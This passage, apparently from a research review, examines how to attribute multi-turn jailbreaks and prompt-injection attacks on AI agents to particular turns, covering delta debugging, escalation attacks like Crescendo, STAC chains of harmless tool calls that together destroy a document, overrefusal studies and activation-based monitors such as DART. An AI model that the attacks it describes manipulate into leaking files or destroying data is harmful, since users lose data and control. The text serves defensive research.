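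| 4 | c4, c5 | No | Split into single components |
| 5 | c4 | No | Continue |
| 6 | c5 | No | Test the complements |
| 7 | c3, c5 | No | Continue |
| 8 | c3, c4 | No | Stop and return {c3, c4, c5} |

If the investigator lists the same components from last to first, the algorithm takes 15 tests. It removes c4 at the eighth test, because c1 still supplies the role claim, and removes c2 at the thirteenth. It returns {c1, c3, c5}.

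Both answers are correct. Removing any single member of either set stops the email, and the sets are the same size, so searching for the smallest set would not single one out. The office rule violates unambiguity because c3 and c5, the two components the sets share, do not produce the email without a role claim.

A single run of the algorithm shows that the planted note, the final request and one of the two role claims are together sufficient to produce the email. The order of deletion alone determines which role claim remains, so an investigator who called the result "the cause" would blame whichever claim that order kept. Running the deletion in both directions finds both sets here. The note and the request appear in both, so the email depends on each of them, while either role claim can replace the other. In a long conversation, the number of 1-minimal sets can grow exponentially, and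 no fixed number of runs is certain to find them all.

The distinction matters for repairs because removing c4 prevents the email in the reduced conversation {c3, c4, c5} but not in the original, which still contains c1. A repair works on the full conversation only if it removes at least one member of every sufficient set. FALAT searches for the smallest set of corrections that does this, so its result may differ from ddmin's.

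Zeller and Hildebrandt also describe a more general algorithm, dd, which starts with a failing input and a working one. It shrinks the first and enlarges the second until they differ by as little as possible. For the office agent, it could end with {c3, c5}, which does not send the email, and {c1, c3, c5}, which does. These differ by c1. An equally good pair is {c1, c3} and {c1, c3, c5}, which differ by c5. With a suitable pair, any component except c2 can be the difference, so which one looks decisive depends on which other components the investigator keeps.

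### When the test is random

The office rule gives the same answer every time, but a real agent does not. Suppose that it sends the file in 70% of re-runs when a sufficient set is present and in 30% when a needed component is missing. A single run then gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time. Running each test several times and going with the majority reduces the error slowly:

| Runs per test | Chance of a wrong verdict |
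|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 31 | 1% |

These error rates are for a single test, and ddmin runs many. With 15 runs per test, the chance that at least one of the eight verdicts in the table above is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 37 runs per test, or 296 re-runs in total, for a conversation with only five components. A conversation with 40 components could need up to 25,800 re-runs, even at 15 runs per test.

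If the investigator wrongly concludes that the failure has gone, an unnecessary component stays in the set. If they wrongly conclude that it persists, the algorithm permanently discards a component that mattered.

An investigator who runs an open model can avoid the repetition. Shah observed that a local model replays a run exactly if it uses a fixed random seed and handles one request at a time. However, the test result may hold only for that seed. Deleting even an irrelevant message changes the text the model reads, which can change the words it samples and, in a borderline case, whether it sends the file.

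The agent's surroundings can also vary. Shen and colleagues replayed 94 recorded runs of coding agents and reproduced only 70 exactly. In the other 24, commands printed values that change from run to run, such as random tokens. The first mismatch typically appeared around step 17. They dropped those runs instead of patching them, because an agent that continues from a different state has a different history.

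A yes-or-no verdict also hides gradual effects. For example, a conversation might produce the unsafe action 90% of the time, with three of its messages each adding 10 percentage points. Deleting those messages one after another lowers the rate to 80%, 70% and 60%. An investigator who counts any rate above 50% as a failure would report all three as unnecessary, although together they account for a third of the risk. Delta debugging with a fixed threshold therefore tends to return a small set even when the failure built up gradually. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% with 5% error in each direction would take about 130 runs per test.

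### Deleting parts of a dialogue

The guarantee also depends on what the investigator treats as one component. *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026) gives an extreme example from ordinary software, a 95-kilobyte program that crashes a compiler. Delta debugging, treating each byte as a component, took 232,803 tests to reduce the program to 45,061 bytes. That result was 1-minimal because no single byte could be removed without losing the crash. The paper's method first infers which pieces belong together, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket, and reduced the program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests.

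Agent trajectories contain similar pairs of tool calls and outputs. Several model providers reject a conversation history that includes a tool output without the matching tool call. Deleting either half makes the record invalid, so a procedure that only deletes single items would keep both, even if the agent never needed them. The call and its output should therefore count as one component. It is less clear whether a user message and the model's reply should also form one component, because separating them lets the investigator find out which one mattered.

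Deleting even a sensibly chosen unit can leave a dialogue that makes no sense. If the office agent had listed three files and the user had replied "the second one", deleting the list would leave the reply with nothing to refer to. The agent would probably ask what the user meant instead of sending the file, but that would not show that it had resisted the manipulation. Zeller and Hildebrandt allow a test to come out "unresolved" in such cases, but ddmin still keeps the list in the final set because it accepts a deletion only when the failure persists. A reader may then take the list for part of the manipulation when it only identified the file the user wanted. An investigator can reduce this problem by replacing the list with a neutral sentence that names the same files.

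Deletion also worsens the weakness of fixed replays. It can leave several of the user's later messages responding to answers that are no longer in the conversation, which makes the deleted turns look more necessary than they were.

Monotonicity is doubtful in conversations too. An early request that makes the agent suspicious can reduce the chance of the unsafe action later, so a conversation without it may be more dangerous than the full one. Even when a large part of the conversation does not cause the failure, a smaller piece of it might, and an investigator who skips testing smaller pieces to save computation could miss it.

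### Delta debugging on language models

The most direct use of deletion so far is on single prompts. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies overrefusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a running Python process. Its program deletes sentences, then words, for as long as the model still refuses, which in this example leaves the word "kill". A small classifier, which agreed with human reviewers on 394 of 400 replies, decides whether each reply is a refusal. Finding the fragment took about 14 calls to the model per prompt, far fewer than a conversation would need. The prompts averaged only 8 words in one test set and 18 in the other, and the model answered each version once, at its least random setting.

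The program then rewrites the fragment and leaves the rest of the prompt and the model unchanged. Across six models, this ended the refusal for 86% of the shorter prompts but only 52% of the longer ones. Rewriting the entire prompt worked for 83% of the shorter prompts and 64% of the longer ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap on the longer prompts to other triggers that the targeted edit leaves in place, much as c1 remains after an investigator removes c4. Some edits may also have failed because the new wording still sounded risky. Zhou and colleagues return one fragment per prompt, but they acknowledge that there may be several and warn against treating the one returned as "the unique root cause".

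*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses delta debugging to shorten a few-shot prompt, which shows a model worked examples before giving it a task. The examples turned programming requests into logical formulas. In place of a failure, the algorithm preserved the correct behaviour, which was producing the same formulas as with the full prompt. Across six open models and two randomness settings, it removed between 38% and 87% of the prompt's 1,749 characters, and 65% on average. These figures all come from that one prompt.

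They repeat each successful test and treat it as unresolved if the second run disagrees. Under the 70% and 30% rates used earlier, a bad deletion would pass both runs 9% of the time, and a good one 49% of the time. The rule therefore protects against removing too much, but it also keeps material that could have gone. The rule was not completely reliable. When they ran each shortened prompt ten more times, only four of the six models matched the original output every time at the less random setting, and three did at the more random one.

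The shortened prompts also differed between models. At the less random setting, the prompt shortened on Qwen-2.5-32B did not produce usable output on any of the other five models, although prompts shortened on two other models worked on every model. Investigators who cannot run an agent's own model sometimes use an open model instead. These results suggest that a set of turns that is enough for the substitute may not be enough for the agent.

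*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) also applies deletion to agent trajectories, though not manipulated ones. It starts with successful bug fixes by coding agents and removes edits as long as the tests still pass. In one fix to the Linux kernel, 3 of the 21 changed lines were enough. On kernel bugs, the method shortened the code changes by 18% to 33%, depending on the agent system. It works backwards from the latest edits and removes whole rounds of edits before individual ones. This took roughly half as many test runs as delta debugging on the finished code.

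Repeating the deletions until no more edits can be removed guarantees a 1-minimal set. A single pass gave the same result in 96.4% of cases, so procedures that need much less computation than full ddmin may be good enough. But Mathai and colleagues re-run only the tests on the edited code, not the agent. They therefore avoid the main difficulties with a conversation, which are regenerating replies and determining how the agent would have behaved with a different history.

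No published study appears to have applied ddmin to recorded multi-turn attacks. In the closest work, Subramanian and colleagues delete up to 15% of the user's words from such conversations and check whether the final reply becomes safe. They look for a small deletion that prevents the failure, while ddmin searches for a small part of the conversation that is enough to produce it. In the office example, their method could return the planted note alone, while ddmin returns three components.

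### How much of an attack is needed to repeat it

The best evidence that large parts of an attack can go comes from a simpler kind of deletion. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, take a recorded attack on a chat model, remove the attacker's earliest messages, and run the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation. The target model writes all its replies afresh. A judge scores the result, and the effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that reaches the original score:

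H = min { k : score of the last k messages alone ≥ original score − ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance that depends on the scoring method. The effective-horizon ratio is H divided by the number of messages in the original attack, and it is 1 if every message was needed.

Wei and colleagues describe a five-turn attack in which the judge's scores rose from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale. In a new conversation, the last message alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5, so the final message needed only one earlier turn to reach the full score. The horizon is therefore 2 and the ratio 0.4.

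They measured two automated attack systems, each limited to five turns:

| | X-Teaming | TROJail |
|---|---|---|
| Model writing the attack | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained for the task |
| Target model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Judge | GPT-4o, five-point scale | HarmBench classifier |
| Average ratio, two-turn attacks | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Both systems used the same 200 harmful requests. Because few X-Teaming attacks succeeded at five turns, Wei and colleagues repeated that part with 1,500 requests and obtained 111 successful five-turn attacks. The average ratio for these attacks was 0.51.

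A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of two-turn X-Teaming attacks and 64% of two-turn TROJail attacks. The ratio falls as attacks get longer, but the number of messages needed rises. For X-Teaming, the average rises from about 1.5 messages in two-turn attacks to about 2.6 in five-turn attacks, where the ratio is 0.51. This is good evidence against the idea that every turn is necessary. It is weaker evidence that a *small* set is enough, because five-turn attacks still needed about half of their messages, and nobody knows whether the number would level off in attacks of 20 or 50 turns.

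The method removes messages only from the beginning, so it keeps unnecessary messages in the middle and cannot show which of the remaining messages matter. For the components of the office conversation, it would return c3, c4 and c5, and it could never find the other sufficient set, {c1, c3, c5}. If the harmless request c2 had come between c4 and c5, the shortest ending that works would have included it. The horizon can therefore be larger than the number of messages an attack needs.

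Chance can push the result the other way, because the definition takes the shortest ending that reaches the score and Wei and colleagues leave repeated replays to future work. Suppose an attack depends on its first message, and each of the four shorter endings has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck. At least one of them would then succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). If the full attack always worked when repeated, the average ratio would be 0.67, even though the true value is 1. A replay can also fail by bad luck, which lengthens the horizon, so the size of the overall bias is unknown. The definition gives no value when even the full sequence fails to reach its original score again.

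The result also depends on one judge for each attack system, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Both targets are open chat models from 2024 and had no tools or memory in the experiment. An office agent may depend on an early tool output in a way that a chat model does not depend on an early question.

The most useful idea in the paper is the distinction between the turns needed to find an attack and those needed to repeat it. An attacker may spend three turns learning how the model responds before writing the two messages that work. Those two messages can then succeed in a new conversation, because they already contain what the attacker learned. The early turns influenced the outcome through the attacker's choice of words, and a replay that keeps those words fixed cannot measure that influence. Wei and colleagues are explicit that a short horizon does not make the removed turns useless. (Their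 separate finding that a defence can learn almost as well from rewards that reach back only a few turns concerns the training signal, not what the target model needs to read.)

The choice between these sets depends on the investigator's purpose. Testing whether an update has fixed the model requires the messages that reproduce the attack, and a shorter list makes the test quicker to run. A monitor meant to stop attackers while they are still searching for a successful attack also needs the earlier turns, where that search takes place.

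A single successful replay also doesn't show how reliably the shorter version works. If the full attack succeeds nine times in ten and the last two messages alone succeed five times in ten, one successful replay of those two messages gives a horizon of 2. Yet the early turns nearly doubled the success rate. Running both versions many times would show the difference.

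## The view that the failure builds up over the whole conversation

On the cumulative view, each turn raises the risk a little, and the agent takes the unsafe action once the total is high enough, so no small set of turns is the cause. This fits gradual attacks such as Crescendo and the fact that every reply depends on the whole history. It also explains why a shortened attack can succeed in one replay and still be much less reliable than the full one.

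Researchers who say that a failure builds up can mean different things. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. Under the accumulation hypothesis, an attack succeeds because of the volume of context, whatever it contains. Under the organisation hypothesis, it succeeds because of how the attacker arranges the harmful aim across turns, even when the amount of context stays the same. A third possibility is diffuse causation, in which each action is harmless and only the combination causes damage. An agent could cause such damage without becoming any less careful during the conversation.

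These claims predict different results. If volume alone matters, unrelated text of the same length should weaken the agent as much as manipulation does. If the organisation of the turns matters, repeating or shuffling them should make the attack fail more often. If the cause is spread across many turns, a check that judges each action separately should miss the attack, however good the check is.

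### Four turns that matter equally

Suppose that four turns each give the agent independent evidence that a request is legitimate. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), so it is natural to let each turn add a fixed amount. Let the log-odds of the unsafe action start at −4 and let each turn add 1.5:

log-odds = −4 + 1.5 × (number of turns present)

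| Turns removed | Log-odds | Probability of the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Any one | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Any two | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Any three | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| All four | −4.0 | 0.02 |

No single removal makes the action unlikely, although every turn matters equally. The question of which turn caused it has no right answer.

An investigator could still conclude that one turn was decisive. Suppose they replay the conversation four times, deleting a different turn each time. Each replay has a 62% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one ends safely is 1 − 0.62⁴, or 85%. In 36% of cases exactly one ends safely, which looks like clear evidence that the turn deleted in that replay was decisive.

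Delta debugging with a threshold of 50% would delete one turn and keep the other three, even with enough runs to measure each rate accurately. It returns turns 2, 3 and 4 if it works from the beginning of the conversation, and turns 1, 2 and 3 if it works from the end. Turns 2 and 3 look indispensable because they appear in both results, but they are no different from the others.

Leave-one-out with many replays does better, because it gives every turn the same score, about 0.26. But the four scores add up to 1.03, while the turns together raise the probability by only 0.86, so the scores are not shares of the responsibility. The Shapley values are about 0.22 each and do add up to 0.86.

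Interaction is also hard to interpret here. The turns do not interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, any two turns have an interaction of 0.14 when the other two are absent and −0.10 when the other two are present. An investigator could therefore conclude that both turns are needed or that one can replace the other, depending on whether the other two remained in the conversation.

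### Repeated requests and organised escalation

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested accumulation against organisation in two experiments. In the first, they put 100 harmful requests to four chat models in three ways: once and directly, repeatedly with minor rewording after each refusal, and at the end of a conversation that escalated from safe, related topics. The last two could take up to ten turns each. GPT-4o judged every reply on a five-point scale, and an attempt succeeded if any reply scored at least 4.

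| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Organised escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Repetition raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points over a single request. Escalation beat repetition by 35 to 59 points, far more than chance could explain with 100 requests. The attacker's advantage therefore does not come simply from having more attempts.

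The experiment gives weaker evidence about volume, because the two longer conversations differ in more than organisation. Repeating a refused request fills the history with refusals, which may make another refusal more likely, while escalation fills it with cooperative answers on a related topic. Refusals also tend to be short, so the histories probably differ in length even when they have the same number of turns. A better control would put a friendly, unrelated conversation of the same length before the harmful request.

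The second experiment is closer to a fair comparison. It used seven open models and 50 harmful final questions, each preceded by the same number of auxiliary questions, which an existing dataset labels by how malicious they are. The auxiliary questions either became steadily more malicious, stayed at a low level, or covered the available levels in a random order.

| Target model | Rising | Low level repeated | Random order |
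|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna-13b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

In the reported figures, the rising schedule ties with an alternative on three of the seven models, although Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe it as the strongest on all seven. Repeating mild questions worked just as well on both Vicuna models, and a random order worked just as well on Mistral. The gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 on Qwen2 amount to two or three answers out of 50. The rising schedule clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3.

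The Vicuna results fit neither hypothesis in its simple form. A random order cut the success rate to about a quarter even with the same number of turns, so volume alone cannot explain the results. Escalation cannot explain them either, because the attack worked equally well without it. One possible explanation is that, for these models, the attack needed only a mild beginning, which a random order often lacks.

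A further test fixed the final level of malice and varied only how the increase was spread over four steps. Success at the last step ranged from 0.10 to 1.00 on Qwen2 and from 0.20 to 0.96 on Llama-3, and the best schedule differed between models. In one schedule, success on Qwen2 fell from 0.90 at the second step to 0.10 at the fourth. More context can therefore make a model safer, which contradicts the idea that risk grows with every turn. This drop is also a counterexample to the monotonicity that delta debugging assumes.

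These numbers are noisy, though. A steadily rising schedule appears in both sets of results, and its success rate on ChatGLM was 0.74 in one and 0.96 in the other. On Llama-3, the rates were 0.82 and 0.68. The two set-ups may differ in details, but gaps this large are a reason not to rely on small differences between schedules.

Planning also seems to matter when the number of turns is capped. In another comparison, with at most seven turns per attack, an attacker following one fixed plan succeeded against GPT-4o in 54% of cases, while one that reasoned over the full history and chose among several plans succeeded in 82%. Against Gemini-3.1-Flash, the newest model tested, the figures were 27% and 47%. The stronger attacker had both more plans and better judgement about which to use, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed.

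The other models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The effect of organisation may also have changed. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues cautiously describe their main results as consistent with organisation contributing something beyond the volume of context.

### Reading, arguing and changed answers

The best evidence for accumulation comes from conversations without an attacker. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions, had them debate or read for a while, and then asked the same questions again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, to see whether their actions changed along with their answers.

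After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its actions. When one model tried to persuade the other over two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the change in actions kept growing. An investigator who looked only at what an agent said would therefore conclude that the later rounds had little effect.

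Reading alone had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Random variation when a question is repeated probably explains little of GPT-5's figure, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after doing its own research on the same topics. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while with progressive texts it usually came early or not at all.

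These results don't show that length matters regardless of content, because the models were given arguments for a position. When the Turn Surgery experiments on ordinary tasks replaced the model's earlier replies with filler, the length of the filler made almost no difference. Pure accumulation therefore has the weakest support of the three versions of the cumulative view.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find which sentences caused the shift. They blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. They conclude that the shift comes from the overall framing of the text rather than from particular pieces of information.

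Their figures for Grok 4 also fit the explanation that the text contains many copies of a small cause, rather than one cause spread thinly over the whole text. With conservative texts, blanking out the ten most relevant sentences left a shift of 86.7%, and giving the model *only* those ten sentences produced a shift of 76.7%. The ten sentences were nearly enough to produce the shift, but not necessary for it. The two role claims in the office conversation follow the same pattern, since either can replace the other. An effect that survives every deletion may therefore have either kind of cause.

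### The same reply after more turns

Researchers can also look for a gradual change inside the model. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo attacks on two versions of Llama-3-8B: the standard model and one with an added defence called circuit breakers, which trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content.

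They trained a classifier on each model's internal activations to tell harmful single exchanges from benign ones, and both classifiers were right more than 99% of the time on new single exchanges. They then took the final, harmful reply of each attack and varied only how many of the preceding turns they gave the model along with it. Because the reply's wording stayed the same, any change in the classification had to come from the history.

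As Bullwinkel and colleagues added turns, the classifiers generally labelled less of the reply as harmful. By the full conversation, the model's internal state was closer to its state for benign text than for harmful text. They suggest that each request lacks an explicitly harmful context, so the model stays in a "benign" region and complies at every step. This may be why circuit breakers, which reduced the success of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, transfer poorly to multi-turn attacks. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the standard model.

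The results support the view that earlier turns contribute to the failure, but not that every turn contributes equally. In four of the five attacks, the largest drop usually came when the model read one earlier turn in addition to the last. This resembles the effective-horizon result, in which a few final messages were often enough to repeat an attack.

Splitting the conversation into turns also made little difference. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the model the whole history as a single user message, the classifier results were nearly identical. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some attacks and changed little in others. In those attacks, the content of the user's messages seems to matter more than the model having agreed to them one at a time.

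Five attacks on two versions of one small model are a narrow basis for a general account. The classifiers were also trained on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may respond to some difference other than harmfulness. Their comparisons did not include an unrelated conversation of the same length, so they cannot rule out that any long history might make a reply look more benign.

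### Harmless actions that combine into damage

A failure can build up in tool-using agents in a way it cannot in chat models, because an agent's actions change the world between turns. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that compresses an important document, deletes the original because a copy now exists, and later clears out old archives to save space. Each request seems routine, but together they destroy every copy of the document.

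If either the second or third action is removed, the document survives. If the first is removed and the later actions stay fixed, the second action destroys the document immediately, so leave-one-out gives the compression a score of 0. But the compression made deleting the original look safe, and without it the agent might well refuse the deletion if allowed to respond. Only a replay that lets the agent choose again can detect this effect.

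STAC contains 483 cases built from chains of two to six tool calls. Every call except the last must be harmless by itself. A program plans each chain and runs it in a simulated environment to confirm that it works. The agent under test receives a conversation in which the earlier calls have already happened, and an automated attacker has up to three turns to get the agent to make the last one. Averaged over eight models, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases.

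The most useful comparison is between the full attack and a single request for the last step, made without the earlier conversation. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time and the single request succeeded 72.8% of the time. The earlier steps clearly helped, but the agent usually agreed to the final request without them.

Retries may account for several points of the difference in this comparison, because the single request was one attempt while the full attack allowed up to three. In the main tests on GPT-4.1, success rose from 87.4% on the first attempt to 93.4% on the third. Another limit of the comparison is that the judge scores how close the agent comes to making the last tool call, which measures the agent's willingness, not whether the call would do damage by itself. In the document example, clearing out old archives would be harmless if the original still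 existed.

The earlier steps in these tests are also fabricated. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could insert such steps through a stolen account or a system that accepts old message logs, but the main results do not show how often an agent would take every step in a live conversation. In a comparison on only 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, the full method succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases, while an improvised attack succeeded in 12.5%. The attacker saw only descriptions of the tools.

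If the danger lies in the combination, asking the agent to consider the whole conversation should help. Li, He and colleagues tested this with an instruction to summarise the user's overall intent, and GPT-4.1 still failed in 87.0% of cases by the third attempt, compared with 93.4% without a defence. Asking the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call worked better at first, reducing failures from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate was back up to 86.7% by the third attempt. Having the full history in view is evidently not enough if the model does not recognise what the actions add up to. (Defences trained on whole conversations are a separate matter.)

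*Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, a related benchmark of harmful single-turn tasks rewritten as sequences of user turns. Spreading the tasks over several turns raised the attack success rate by 16.1% on average across open and closed models. The paper also proposes ToolShield, a defence in which the agent tests each new tool on cases it invents, observes the effects, and records safety lessons for later use. ToolShield reduced attack success by 30% on average.

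ToolShield also held up better than the other defences in the STAC tests. GPT-4.1 with ToolShield failed in 68.5% of cases on the first attempt and 78.1% by the third. In these tests, ToolShield drew its lessons from earlier attacks in the same environments, an advantage the other defences did not have.

MT-AgentRisk is a less pure example of diffuse causation than STAC. When Li, He and colleagues applied its method to their own environments, their judge flagged 27.4% of its prompts as harmful and none of STAC's, so some of MT-AgentRisk's steps can reveal the attack on their own. They were comparing their own method, STAC, with a rival, but the difference is large and follows from the design, since only STAC requires the earlier steps to be harmless.

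### How much of the trajectory carries the attack

Benchmarks differ in how thinly they spread an attack, and this affects which view they seem to support. Signal density measures it as

k / T

where T is the number of segments in a trajectory and k is the number that carry the attack. In MT-AgentRisk every turn advances the harmful task, so the density is 1.0. In ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise normal agent runs, an average run has 6.7 segments, of which 1.8 are planted, and the reported density is 0.26.

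These values describe how the benchmark designers built the attacks, not how many segments an attack needs. If each of the five components of the office conversation counts as a segment, its density is 0.8, because everything except the harmless file request contributes to the attack. Yet three components are enough to produce the email. An attack with a density of 1.0 could therefore still succeed without several of its turns.

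Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, use both benchmarks to test a monitor called DART, which extends the study of internal activations from chat models to agents. For DART, a segment is a new user message or tool output, together with whatever the agent wrote since the previous one. If h_i is the model's internal state before segment i and h_{i+1} is the state after it, the segment's score is

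r_i = (h_{i+1} − h_i) · u

where u is a direction that separates harmful changes from benign ones in training examples. The monitor adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

A_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u

The intermediate states cancel in the running total, so it depends only on the first and current states. One large jump and four small steps can therefore produce the same alarm. The running total can detect a failure that built up gradually, but an alarm is not evidence that the failure was gradual.

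A simple version of the monitor caught only 7% to 40% of attacks on ASEval. The main problem was drift during normal work. In one test on two models, the running total peaked at the first segment, before any attack had begun, in all 40 harmful runs on each model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then removed from u the directions in which benign runs usually vary. These directions mainly reflected the position in the trajectory, the difference between tool outputs and user messages, and the tool in use. The corrected monitor caught 60% to 85% of attacks without false alarms.

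This correction also affects how to interpret the Crescendo study. A model's internal states change over a conversation even when nothing is wrong, so a trend across turns should be compared with the trend in a benign conversation.

On MT-AgentRisk, the corrected monitor flagged every attack, with false alarms on 12% of benign runs. It then reminded the agent of the danger and pointed to the segment with the highest score. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on average over six models, compared with 55% for ToolShield. On ASEval it fell from 97% to 52%. Success here means only that the agent did not refuse in its final response, a looser standard than completing the harmful task.

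The scores also partly support the opposing view. On ASEval, the segment with the largest score was a planted one in 78% to 83% of cases for five of the six models, compared with 22% to 30% expected by chance. When an attack occupies a small part of the trajectory, the internal change is often concentrated there. MT-AgentRisk cannot test this because every segment carries the attack, so any choice would be correct. DART also does not replay the run without the chosen segment, so even a correct choice does not show that the agent would have behaved safely without it.

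### Indispensable turns in an organised attack

Someone who thinks a small set of turns is enough can accept that organisation matters. An organised conversation may succeed where a shuffled one fails because two or three turns have to come in a particular order, while the rest make no difference. If the user of the office agent asked for "the usual pack" before the agent had read the planted note, the agent would have no outside address to send it to. Shuffling the conversation would often prevent the email, even though two of its five components are unnecessary. Repeating only the harmless file request would also prevent it, because the essential components would be missing.

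To separate the two explanations, an investigator would have to delete one turn at a time from an organised attack and replay each version many times. If the failure builds up evenly, every deletion should lower the success rate by a similar, moderate amount. If a few turns are indispensable, most deletions should leave the rate unchanged and a few should bring it close to zero. In the additive example, distinguishing 88% from 62% with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 55 runs of each version, or 275 for the original and the four versions with a turn deleted. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues changed whole schedules, and Li, He and colleagues removed whole histories, so their comparisons cannot distinguish these patterns.

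## How often changing one user turn averts the unsafe response

One way to test the three views is to change one turn at a time in many manipulated conversations and re-run the model after each change. Subramanian and colleagues come closest to this with their dataset MTAG-Bench, for which they replaced selected user turns in 1,217 conversations that contained an unsafe reply. The conversations average about nine user turns and are chats without tools, so the failure is something the model wrote, not an action it took.

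In 516 of these conversations, an attacking model wrote each message after seeing the target's last reply. In the other 701, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra wrote all the user's messages in advance. Replaying a conversation with the user's messages fixed is therefore more realistic for the second group.

### Replacing a turn with neutral text

A judge model scores the replies, and the labelling starts from the first one that is clearly unsafe. Subramanian and colleagues choose up to four user turns, some close to that reply and some earlier, and up to six spans, which are passages inside those turns. They replace one turn or span at a time with neutral text, keep the user's other messages, and have the model write its replies again. A whole turn becomes a bland request such as "What are the main considerations we have covered so far?", and a span becomes a phrase such as "the general topic being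 discussed". The effect is the fall in the unsafe score:

Δ = score with the original text − score with the neutral text

A fall of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence that the text contributed to the failure, and a fall of 0.25 to 0.40 counts as weak evidence.

Replacing a turn can produce strong evidence without averting the failure. In the conversations written in advance, a reply is unsafe if it scores at least 0.50 and the judge is confident enough. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as strong evidence, but the reply may still be unsafe. A fall from 0.60 to 0.25 makes the reply acceptable but counts as only weak evidence.

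The procedure deals with randomness better than most replay methods. The model runs without randomness in its word choice, and Subramanian and colleagues discard any trial in which an unedited re-run fails to reproduce the stored conversation exactly, so each edited run has a true baseline. But they test each edit with only one wording and one run, and in a borderline case the result may depend on which bland sentence replaced the turn. They also replace some passages they expect to be irrelevant, but keep these as controls only if the score barely moves. The controls therefore can't show how often an irrelevant edit would change the outcome.

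### Conversations with no supported span

Two annotators read the 182 adversarial conversations in the test set without seeing the labels and judged whether each outcome was unsafe or partly unsafe.

| Largest effect of replacing a span | All conversations | Test conversations | Test conversations that both annotators judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (at least 0.40) | 632 | 95 | 80 (84.2%) |
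| Weak (0.25 to 0.40) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| None supported | 579 | 86 | 36 (41.9%) |

Neutralising a single passage had a strong effect in 52% of the conversations. This does not establish that the failures in the other 48% built up gradually, with no single part mattering on its own.

In 40 of the 86 test conversations without a supported span, neither annotator thought the outcome was unsafe, so there was no failure for an edit to avert.

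The search was also incomplete. It tested at most four of the about nine user turns in a conversation, so it may not have tested the turn that mattered. It would also miss two interchangeable passages, like the role claims in the office conversation, because changing one leaves the other in place.

Replacing a whole turn can avert the unsafe response where replacing a span within it does not, and Subramanian and colleagues label whole turns separately. Across the dataset, 824 conversations have at least one supported turn but only 638 have a supported span, so at least 186 of the 579 conversations without a supported span must have a supported turn.

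A better estimate comes from the 117 test conversations that both annotators judged unsafe. In 93 of them (79%), replacing at least one user turn lowered the score by 0.25 or more. In the other 24, no tested single-turn edit lowered the score that much, but some of these conversations may have had a decisive turn that nobody tested.

### Why 79% does not settle the matter

Part of this result is close to automatic, so it is weaker evidence for the single-step view than it looks. Replacing the message that makes the harmful request will usually prevent the harmful answer, however much the earlier turns prepared for it. For example, if the user of the office agent had asked for a summary instead of "the usual pack", the agent would have had nothing to send. The label is the same whether a turn makes the request or prepares for it.

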